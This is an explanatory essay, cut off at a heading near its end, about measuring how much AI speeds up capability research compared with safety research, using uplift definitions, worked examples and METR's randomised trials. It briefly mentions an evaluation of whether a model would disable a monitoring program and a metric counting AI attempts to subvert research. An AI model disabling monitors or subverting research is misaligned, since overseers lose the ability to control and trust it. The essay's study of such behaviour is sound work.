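# Measuring how much AI speeds up alignment research compared with capability research

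## What the comparison is and why it is made

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use it in their own research. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own for minutes or hours at a time, draft the code for experiments, monitor training runs and help interpret results. Some of this research aims to make AI models more capable, and some aims to make them safe. AI may not speed up both kinds of research equally. Comparing the speedups requires measuring how long each kind of work takes with AI and estimating how long it would have taken without it.

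The practice has grown quickly. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own use of agents, reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation by mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the staff's total working time.

### Two kinds of research

Safety research aims to make AI systems safe or to find out whether they are. It includes alignment research (getting systems to pursue what their developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations of dangerous behaviour, and methods of oversight. Capability research aims to make AI systems more capable or cheaper. It covers training methods, data, efficiency, and agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks).

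An invented but ordinary week in each field makes the difference easier to see. An interpretability researcher suspects that a language model internally represents whether a prompt is a test or a real request. On Monday she narrows this to a claim that an experiment could support. She collects a few hundred prompts of each kind, writes code to record the model's internal numerical states, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only those states. By Wednesday the classifier is right 95% of the time, but she worries that the test prompts are longer and the classifier has only picked up on length. She rebuilds the dataset, runs everything again, and on Friday writes up a weaker claim than she would have made on Wednesday.

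An evaluation builder wants to know whether a model would disable a monitoring program if that helped it finish a job. He designs forty small software tasks in which a monitor obstructs the work, writes a program to score them, and runs several models. One model never touches the monitor. He reads its transcripts and finds that in half the tasks it gave up before reaching the monitor, so he has to decide whether its score of zero reflects good behaviour or a bad test, and then he redesigns the tasks.

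The training-efficiency engineer wants to train the same model with less computing power. She suspects that one step of training leaves the chips idle, so she rewrites that step in CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips) and compares the old and new code in short training runs. The new code processes 4% more text per second, and the model's prediction error is unchanged. At a larger scale, the gain shrinks to 3%. She merges the code and posts the results.

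All three chose a question, designed a test of it, wrote code, ran it, analysed the results and wrote them up. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of over sixty tasks in AI research and development (AI R&D) from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, lists nearly the same phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), researchers similarly described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly but implementation is slow. Since both kinds of research involve a good deal of implementation, coding agents should help both, so it makes sense to compare them.

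The weeks differ most in how they end. The engineer had ground truth, an independent answer that shows whether an output is right or wrong, and could therefore check that the new code was faster and the error was the same. The interpretability researcher had no ground truth on Wednesday. Partly for this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities, but it does not present this as a finding.

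Alignment research and capability research differ in purpose, so the line between them is blurry in places. OpenAI's account of how its researchers improve a model includes writing evaluations to judge performance and catching "unsafe or misaligned behavior during training". An hour spent on either task could count as either kind of research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how much computing power goes to capability work, and it devotes a whole supplement to where that work stops and other research begins. Comparing speedups requires drawing the same line first, and two analysts who classify the borderline hours differently could get different results from the same records.

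### The speedup ratio

Speedup here means the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so that 2x means half the time. (Other definitions count value or quality as well as hours.) The quantity of interest is the speedup ratio:

$$\text{speedup ratio} = \frac{\text{capability speedup}}{\text{safety speedup}}$$

If AI cuts the engineer's forty-hour project to ten hours and the interpretability researcher's to twenty, the speedups are 4x and 2x, and the ratio of the first to the second is 2. A ratio above 1 means AI speeds up capability research more than safety research.

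The size of the ratio matters because AI companies intend to automate AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and one reason it gives is that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Under this plan, the same technology would speed up both building more powerful models and making them safe. OpenAI adds that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

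Suppose the next generation of a model needs twelve months of capability work, its safeguards need twelve months of safety work, and both start together. Without AI, they finish together. If AI speeds up capability work 4x and safety work 2x, the model is ready after three months and the safeguards after six. Although safety research has doubled its pace, the company has a finished model without finished safeguards for three months, and must either wait or go ahead without them. If the speedups were equal (a ratio of 1), there would be no gap, however large they were. With speedups of 4x and 1x (a ratio of 4), the gap would last nine months.

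A ratio above 1 does not settle whether the plan fails, for a few reasons.

Alignment research starts out smaller than capability research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used for AI R&D in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work. That imbalance would remain even if AI sped up both kinds of research equally (a ratio of 1). If AI sped up capability research twice as much (a ratio of 2), safety work would be half as large, relative to capability work, as its share of the inputs suggests.

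A company can also compensate by moving people and computing power to safety, and the ratio would help it estimate how much to move. Restraint on one line of capability work may not be enough to cause this shift. When OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its model Astra in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, but increases for its other models offset about 85% of the drop.

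Speeding up research tasks does not speed up overall progress by the same amount. OpenAI expects its overall pace of research to increase less than the amount of code it writes and the number of experiments it runs, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and computing power is limited. If capability research runs short of computing power sooner than safety research does, which seems plausible for large training runs, the ratio for actual progress would be closer to 1 than the ratio for tasks.

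### Why one figure for AI R&D is not enough

Most published figures concern AI R&D as a whole, and AI R&D, as Chan and colleagues define it, includes safety and security research along with capability research. Nobody can recover the ratio from such a total. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hours of research to do, 90 on capability and 10 on safety, and that with AI the whole of it takes 50 hours. The overall speedup is 2x. That total is compatible with very different splits:

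| Capability hours with AI | Safety hours with AI | Capability speedup | Safety speedup | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 2x | 2x | 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.25x | 1x | 2.25 |
| 48 | 2 | 1.9x | 5x | 0.4 |

In the second row, AI does not speed up safety research, and in the third, it speeds up safety research far more than capability research. Because safety is a small part of the total, the overall figure stays close to the capability figure and changes little with the safety figure.

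Another difficulty is that many of the figures companies publish do not measure speedup. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Because the scale measures who does the work, a task can reach level 4 and still take about as long as before if the supervision is slow.

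A breakdown by phase of research does not help either, because the phases do not separate alignment research from capability research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases and found growth in all of them between January and August 2026, with high-level planning still a minimal fraction. Under this scheme, the interpretability researcher's recording script and the engineer's CUDA code both belong under "build".

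### A programme of metrics

Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that data on the consequences of automating AI R&D are scarce, and that it is unclear, for example, whether productivity improvements differ between safety teams and other teams. They propose fourteen metrics, including the headcount of research staff and the number of times AI systems try to subvert the research process. They advise companies to track progress in automating safety research relative to capability research, and they name three of the metrics for that purpose.

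The cheapest measure is AI performance on evaluations of research skill. These are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. In CORE-Bench, for instance, an AI model has to reproduce the results of published papers using the original code and data. A company could compare improvement on safety tasks with improvement on capability tasks, but it would currently have trouble finding the safety tasks because existing evaluations focus heavily on software engineering. Chan and colleagues call for new ones in areas such as interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to expose its faults). They also warn that models quickly reach the top of a benchmark. This could badly distort the comparison, because once models solve nearly all the capability tasks, further capability gains stop registering while safety scores keep rising, and the two appear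 to converge. Benchmark scores also do not measure how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and uses the company's internal evidence for that.

Comparison trials come closer to measuring how much AI speeds up research. In the version Chan and colleagues describe, people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone all attempt the same research tasks. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, so a difference in results larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the AI. Researchers often call that difference "uplift", though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.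 Chan and colleagues judge that such trials take significantly more effort than the alternatives. Skilled participants are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled they are. This dependence complicates a comparison of two fields, because a trial with veteran engineers on one side and junior safety researchers on the other would mix up the effect of the field with the effect of experience.

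The remaining candidate is a staff survey, which Chan and colleagues consider highly feasible. For each type of task, researchers would estimate their percentage speedup from AI and the hours it saves them each week. The company would then compare teams, for example safety with pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model). Of the three candidates, only the survey could cover everyday work in both fields within weeks. But it would record what researchers believe, and they may overrate a new tool or underrate one they have grown used to. They may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over because they no longer think of them as part of their job. A bias shared equally by both groups would largely cancel in the ratio, but the ratio would be distorted if safety researchers and pre-training engineers misjudged their speedups by different amounts, and a survey alone cannot rule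 that out.

Some of the other metrics apply naturally to only one of the two fields. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. This measures one kind of capability progress fairly well, but safety research has no agreed equivalent.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement since then that uses one method to estimate the speedup for both safety research and capability research. The text of OpenAI's September report does not separate the two. In the same month Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which covers AI's share of AI R&D, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power; its 26% figure is for AI R&D as a whole. The closest outside look came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration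 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually wide access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company may therefore have a breakdown that is not available to anyone outside it.

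What is available is indirect evidence of several kinds, each of which observes something different.

| Kind of evidence | What it observes |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Time taken or results achieved by people whom chance assigns to work with or without AI |
| Matched task suite | AI performance on safety and capability tasks chosen to be alike in stated respects, such as length |
| Experiment with autonomous agents | What AI agents achieve on a research problem with little human help |
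| Time logs and company records | Where researchers' hours, agents' output and computing power go in ordinary work |
| Survey of researchers | How much faster researchers believe AI makes them |
| Expert estimate | What informed people expect for each area of research, often ahead of any data |

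## Definitions of research speedup: time, value and quality

Speedup is simple to calculate when the work stays the same, but it usually changes. A researcher with a coding agent runs experiments she would once have skipped, because they now take her ten minutes instead of a day. Anyone measuring her speedup must choose whether to time the work she would have done before AI or the work she does now. The two answers can differ a great deal, and neither directly measures how much more her work is worth.

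### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), both of METR, give a formula for each of these quantities. They use "uplift" to mean a factor, like speedup. They consider a person who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. One unit of task $j$ takes $t_j^0$ hours without AI and $t_j^1$ hours with it. The person completes $x_j^0$ units before AI is available and $x_j^1$ units afterwards.

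Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI shortens the work the person did before AI:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0}$$

Uplift on new tasks applies the same calculation to the work the person chooses once AI is available, whether or not each task uses AI:

$$\text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}$$

Value uplift compares what the two sets of work are worth, where $u$ stands for whatever the person is trying to maximise, such as profit, papers or research progress:

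$$\text{value uplift} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}$$

If value has no natural unit, one can instead ask how many more hours the person would need to produce equally valuable work without AI.

In an example from METR's plain-language companion to the note, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. Her original day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33x. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5x. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, her output is worth 1.41 times as much as before.

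The order is no accident. Under some assumptions,

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{value uplift} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

Value uplift cannot fall below 1.33x because AI lets the engineer do her old mix of work 1.33 times as fast. If she kept that mix, she could do 1.33 times as much of everything, and her output would be worth 1.33 times as much. She would change the mix only if that made her output more valuable still. Value uplift cannot exceed 1.5x because, without AI, the new day's work would have taken her a day and a half. She could have produced two thirds of it in a day, but she chose her old day's work instead, presumably because it was worth at least as much as that two thirds.

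A. A. Konüs derived the same bounds for the cost of living in 1924, using prices where METR uses hours. The bounds rest on three assumptions. The engineer must allocate her time to maximise value, both before and after AI arrives. Her beliefs about how much AI helps with each task must be accurate. Value must also be homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doing twice as much of everything produces exactly twice the value.

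Different kinds of evidence measure speedup on different sets of tasks. A question such as "how much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?" covers new tasks. In a report on its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) guesses that Anthropic's staff interpret questions about their productivity in this way. Respondents to METR's own survey put their speedup at a median of 3x and their value uplift at 1.4x to 2x. The tasks in randomised trials are neither entirely old nor entirely new, because participants pick them knowing that AI exists but that they may have to work without it. In a later trial, 30% to 50% of the developers METR (2026) asked said they held back some tasks for that reason.

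### The same AI in two kinds of research

An invented example shows what the choice of definition does to the speedup ratio. AI makes coding 4x faster and leaves judgement (deciding what to test and what a result means) unchanged. Before AI, coding takes up 75% of a capability engineer's forty-hour week and 40% of a safety researcher's. The value of each person's work follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics in which each input has an exponent:

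$$\text{value} = (\text{coding})^{\beta} \times (\text{judgement})^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time spent on coding, 0.75 for the engineer and 0.40 for the safety researcher. With this function, the best division of time stays the same when one input takes less time to produce, so both people spend as many hours on coding as before and produce four times as much code.

Before AI, the engineer spent thirty hours a week on coding and ten on judgement. With AI, the same coding takes 7.5 hours and the whole week's work takes 17.5, so her old-task uplift is 40/17.5, or 2.29x. In her new 40-hour week, she produces code that would have taken 120 hours to write by hand and does the same ten hours of judgement, so her new-task uplift is 130/40, or 3.25x. Her value uplift is $4^{0.75}$, or 2.83x. The middle column shows the same calculations for the safety researcher, who spent sixteen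 hours on coding and twenty-four on judgement.

| Definition | Capability engineer | Safety researcher | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 2.29x | 1.43x | 1.60 |
| Value uplift | 2.83x | 1.74x | 1.62 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 3.25x | 2.20x | 1.48 |

Both people use the same AI and get the same help per hour of coding, so the gap comes entirely from the share of their work that is coding. The ratio of their value uplifts is $4^{0.75-0.40}$. If AI sped up judgement as much as coding, the ratio would be 1, whatever the two shares were.

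The ratio varies much less across the definitions than the speedups themselves do, but only while the coding speedup is modest, so the choice of definition will matter more as agents improve. If AI made coding 20x faster, the ratio would be 2.16 on old tasks, 2.85 by value and 1.77 on new tasks. As coding time approaches zero, the old-task ratio levels off at 2.4 and the new-task ratio at just under 1.9, while the value ratio keeps growing.

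The inequality holds for speedups but not for their ratio. In the table, the value ratio is higher than both of the other ratios. An analyst who knew only the old-task and new-task figures could place the engineer's value uplift between 2.29x and 3.25x and the safety researcher's between 1.43x and 2.20x, so the ratio of the two could be anything from 1.04 to 2.28. An analyst who took the capability figure from a survey about current work and the safety figure from a fixed list of older tasks would unknowingly get a ratio at the top of that range.

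The Cobb-Douglas function is itself an assumption, about how far coding can stand in for judgement. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, uses a more general function that lets this vary. In it, value uplift is

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $g$ is the speedup in coding and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when extra code is useless without extra judgement and large when one readily replaces the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where $\sigma$ approaches 1. With $\sigma$ at 0, value uplift in the example falls to the old-task figures of 2.29x and 1.43x. With $\sigma$ at 2, it rises to 3.25x and 2.20x. The ratio stays between 1.48 and 1.64 over that whole range, provided that $\sigma$ is the same in both fields. It may not be. A training engineer can sometimes replace an hour of thought with a sweep over a hundred settings, and it is less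 clear that someone working on a threat model can.

### How the order can fail

Homogeneity is the least plausible of the three assumptions for research, because the easy findings tend to come first. Suppose a safety researcher who does twice as much of everything learns only 1.41 times as much. Her value uplift drops from 1.74x to the square root of that, 1.32x, which is below her old-task uplift of 1.43x. If the engineer's returns do not diminish, the value ratio rises from 1.62 to 2.14, even though AI helps each of them as much as before. The inequality holds again if we measure value in hours, as Cunningham and Whitfill also do, but then the answer depends on whether we start from the old level of value or the new one.

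People also misjudge where AI helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial in which sixteen experienced programmers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Someone that wrong about AI's effect will divide her time badly. Suppose the safety researcher assumes she needs no more code than before, cuts coding from sixteen hours to four, and spends the other twelve on judgement. Her new-task uplift is then 1.30x and her value uplift 1.28x, both below the 1.43x for old tasks.

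METR lists further reasons why the order might reverse. A researcher may sensibly spend a month learning a tool that won't be useful until next year, so the tasks chosen this month are a poor guide to this month's value. There is also no canonical way to divide work into tasks. These problems affect both fields, though perhaps not equally, because a capability engineer who measures her training code every day will find out fairly soon if a tool isn't helping.

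### Cadillac tasks

New-task uplift is most misleading for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, and which are worth much less than the time they would have taken by hand. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken him months, and he had built almost none. They point out that this is evidence that he did not value the apps highly relative to the time they would have taken.

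A few tasks that would have taken much longer without AI can dominate an average speedup. METR imagines someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI, and gets no help with anything else. The uplift on new tasks is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30$, or 3.9x, even though the rest of the person's work goes no faster. For this reason, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats its time-savings estimates of about 1.5x to 13x for seven staff members as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

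Research has many opportunities for such work. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He also notes that the work must have some minimum value. If AI makes it 25x faster, an hour with AI produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. A researcher who spends her time sensibly would only spend that hour on it if the result were worth at least an hour of her ordinary work, so each of the 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour.

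Cadillac tasks can reverse the comparison between fields. If the safety researcher with a new-task uplift of 2.20x spends four of her forty hours on interactive dashboards that AI makes 30x faster, her new-task uplift rises to almost 5x. The speedup ratio, which is the engineer's 3.25x divided by her uplift, then falls from 1.48 to 0.65, and AI appears to favour safety research. But if the dashboards are worth only slightly more than the work she gave up for them, her value uplift is still close to 1.74x. Nobody seems to know which field has more of these tasks.

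Timing a fixed list of old tasks gets round the problem only if the entries on the list are narrow. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* takes its tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. In METR's summary of the calculation, people use Claude for about 11% of that work (weighted by wages) and save 80% of the time when they do, which implies a productivity gain of around 17%. METR thinks this figure is probably too high, even though a list of work from before AI should give a lower bound, because an entry such as translating documents covers many different jobs, and people can move towards the ones Claude does fastest. An entry such as "write experiment code" would have the same fault, since a safety team could spend the same hours on it while shifting from awkward measurements of a model's internal states to routine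 evaluation scripts.

### Quality-adjusted speedup

All of these formulas take for granted that a unit of work done with AI is as good as one done without it. The simplest thing to record is time to completion, which stops when somebody (or some agent) declares the work finished. Quality-adjusted speedup counts hours per result of a given quality:

$$\text{quality-adjusted speedup} = \frac{\text{hours without AI to reach quality } q}{\text{hours with AI to reach quality } q\text{, including checking and rework}}$$

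In a hypothetical example, two tasks each take twenty hours by hand. With an agent, a training engineer has a faster version of her code after five hours, and a half-hour benchmark run confirms the gain. An interpretability researcher also has her analysis after five hours. She spends three more checking it, discovers that the agent's test prompts are all longer than its ordinary prompts, and spends another four rebuilding the dataset and rerunning everything. Measured by time to completion, both speedups are 4x and the ratio is 1. With checking and rework included, the engineer's speedup is 3.6x and the researcher's is 1.7x, a ratio of about 2.2.

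If the researcher had not noticed the fault, she would have recorded a quick success. An adjustment for quality can only account for errors that someone finds, and checking is least reliable where there is no ground truth. Chan and colleagues propose a metric that would help, the proportion of AI-generated code and analyses that turn out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each received. A company that tracked this separately for its safety and capability teams could estimate how much rework each still faced.

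AI can also make work better, in which case time to completion understates the gain. Suppose the researcher still takes the full twenty hours with AI, but finishes with five extra control experiments that would have taken fifteen hours by hand. Time to completion shows no speedup, but work of that standard would have taken her thirty-five hours without AI, so the speedup for that standard is 1.75x. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* separates the two effects by asking AI researchers how much sooner abundant AI labour would have finished one of their past projects, and whether the result could have been better.

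It is hard to decide how much credit documentation should get. Agents write long reports, comment every function and log every run, and a person might need days to do the same. Some of this has real value in safety research, where another team may have to audit the result before anyone relies on it. But crediting every page with the hours a person would have needed to write it repeats the mistake of new-task uplift, since the documentation may be a Cadillac task. Length is also a poor sign of thoroughness. Kwa found that programmers in METR's early-2025 trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. It therefore makes sense to fix the standard $q$ before the work starts, based on what users of the work need, and to give no credit for anything beyond it.

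After adjusting for quality, we still have to choose between old tasks, new tasks and value. The adjustment changes the hours in all three formulas, because $t_j^1$ becomes the time to an acceptable result rather than to a first draft.

### From a researcher's speedup to a field's progress

Because computing power is limited, a field speeds up less than its researchers do. To estimate how much less, analysts treat research progress as a product of labour and compute. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, suggests for AI R&D

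$$\text{research speed} = (\text{labour speedup})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in compute})^{0.45}$$

He defines an N-times labour speedup as AI being as useful as having everybody work N times faster at everything, from coding to meetings. This is close to value uplift. He distinguishes it from having N times as many staff, which is worth much less, and from how much slower the company's current work would go without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. Using 3.25x in the formula instead of the correct 2.83x would overstate the result.

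With compute unchanged, the engineer's 2.83x becomes $2.83^{0.55}$, or 1.77x, a conversion that Kwa also makes. Applying the same exponent to safety research turns 1.74x into 1.36x, and the ratio between the two speedups falls from 1.62 to 1.31. But safety research may well depend less on compute, because much of it consists of argument or experiments on existing models. If its labour exponent were 0.8 (an invented figure), its speedup would be $1.74^{0.8}$, or 1.56x. The ratio would then be 1.14, and most of the gap between the two researchers would be gone.

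How much of it disappears depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, capability research goes 2.07x as fast, compared with 1.56x for safety research. With 0.3, capability research goes only 1.37x as fast, so AI speeds up safety research more, even though the individual safety researcher gains less.

Spending offers one way to estimate the exponents. If a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, each input's exponent equals its share of spending, a standard result that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this to set the labour exponent for R&D in general at 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of R&D expenditure. The exponent for AI may be much lower, since Cunningham and colleagues cite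 an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. A safety exponent of 0.8 would mean that a safety team spends four dollars on people for every dollar of computing. AI companies could check this from their own accounts. For instance, Anthropic gave safety about 6% of its R&D compute in a sampled week. If safety accounted for more than 6% of the research payroll, it was more labour-intensive than the rest of the research. Even if a company does not minimise its costs, its spending shares show what it believes each input contributes.

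More fundamentally, a product with fixed exponents may not be the right formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour replaces compute from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices moved between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour readily replaces compute. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was about zero, which means faster researchers achieve nothing extra without more such experiments. They had only twenty-seven observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If the second result is right, the capability speedup at fixed compute could be close to 1x. Safety research that does not need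 experiments on that scale would escape the bottleneck, and the ratio would drop below 1.

As an easy substitute for better data, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their proposal concerns AI R&D as a whole, but a company could ask the heads of its safety and capability teams the same questions and compare the answers.

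Compute also grows, currently tripling each year according to Kwa, and the effect of this growth can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI assistance. With the exponents above, tripling everyone's compute would speed up capability research by $3^{0.45}$, or 1.64x, and safety research by only $3^{0.2}$, or 1.25x. A comparison of this year's progress with last year's would include that difference and make AI seem to favour capability research more than it does.

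Models improve through larger training runs as well as through research. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to growth in training compute, which faster researchers do not affect. By his figures, a 1.77x speedup in capability research makes models improve $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.77 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.51$ times as fast. This is slightly less than the 1.56x speedup for safety research in the example.

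## Randomised trials of AI assistance

Every definition of speedup compares how long the same work takes with and without AI, but nobody can observe both times. A researcher who has debugged an experiment with an agent cannot debug it for the first time again without one. A randomised trial assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI, so the average time for the tasks done without it shows roughly how long the others would otherwise have taken on average.

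METR has run two randomised trials of AI assistance, both with open-source programmers. Nobody appears to have published one with professional machine-learning researchers. METR's trials are still useful, partly because alignment and capability research both involve a lot of coding, and partly because the second trial ran into problems that a trial with researchers would have to solve.

### METR's first trial

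The first trial tested AI tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues recruited sixteen programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, broke up anything longer than two hours, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that job. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

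Fixing the tasks before random assignment prevents a common measurement error. Other field experiments had counted lines of code or completed pull requests, and AI can inflate both, for instance by making it easy to split one change into three. Becker and colleagues instead recorded the time spent on each task, including time spent on changes requested in review. Because the projects had strict reviewers, finished work met about the same standard with AI as without.

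They estimated the effect with a regression on the logarithm of time:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. The quantity $e^{\beta}$ is the time with AI divided by the time without it, which is the inverse of speedup. Including the forecast adjusts for how hard each task was. In this trial, the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder (programmers expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest), so the raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, while the regression gave 19%.

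Over 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by about 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined twenty-one possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge about how the projects worked. The AI was also unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also too optimistic about it, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. AI could well have produced a large speedup on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

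That qualification affects the comparison between fields, because an engineer who maintains a company's training code is in much the same position as these programmers, whereas an interpretability researcher more often writes a fresh script for one experiment. With the tools of early 2025, AI may therefore have sped up coding in safety research and slowed it in capability research, the reverse of what people usually expect. I would not put much weight on this for current agents, which handle large codebases far better, but it does show that the ratio depends on the kind of code as well as the share of time spent coding.

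Although the programmers misjudged AI's average effect, they ranked their tasks fairly well by how much AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. If people hold back tasks from a trial because they expect AI to help with them, those are therefore likely to be the tasks where AI would help most.

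### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and forty-seven new ones, who together worked on 143 projects and over 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR published the results in February (METR, 2026). The table includes results from both trials, all converted to speedups.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speedup |
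|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI went from slowing work down to speeding it up modestly, or perhaps to having no effect, since both of the later intervals include zero. METR calls the figures very weak evidence about the size of the change and thinks the true speedup was probably higher.

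The main reason is that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part or dropped out, because the trial would have taken AI away for half their tasks. One participant in METR's first trial had already said afterwards that he was unlikely to join another for that reason. As mentioned earlier, 30% to 50% of those who took part in the second trial kept some tasks out of it. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. Others submitted tasks but did not finish them if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of his.

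If programmers withheld even a few tasks on which AI helps greatly, the trial could miss most of the effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and found that AI reduced time by 6% over the whole sample. Suppose that figure was right for nine tenths of the programmers' work, and that they withheld the other tenth, on which AI made them ten times faster. On the logarithmic scale that the regression uses, the true reduction would be 25%, a speedup of 1.33x, but the trial would measure a speedup of only 1.06x.

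TFD tried to estimate the missing part from the data. AI reduced time by 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. For the programmer who gained most, the reduction was 25%. If half of all tasks and programmers were missing, and the missing ones resembled these tasks and this programmer, the overall reduction would be about 20%. TFD offers this only as a rough guide, having picked the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference. I suspect this is still too low, because the calculation can only extrapolate from tasks that people were willing to do by hand, and a task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without is far outside that range.

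METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and believes this contributed to the refusals, although it attributes them mainly to higher expectations of AI. The two trials therefore differ in who took part as well as in the AI they used, which weakens any comparison between them.

Agents also made time harder to record. A programmer may spend ten minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for an hour while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task takes eighty minutes in total but only twenty minutes of the programmer's attention. METR found that people who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, and considers those times unreliable. Researchers running a new trial would have to specify in advance whether they were measuring total time or attention. To measure how much AI reduces the time a researcher spends on a task,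 they should count attention plus any time lost switching between tasks.

### Other designs

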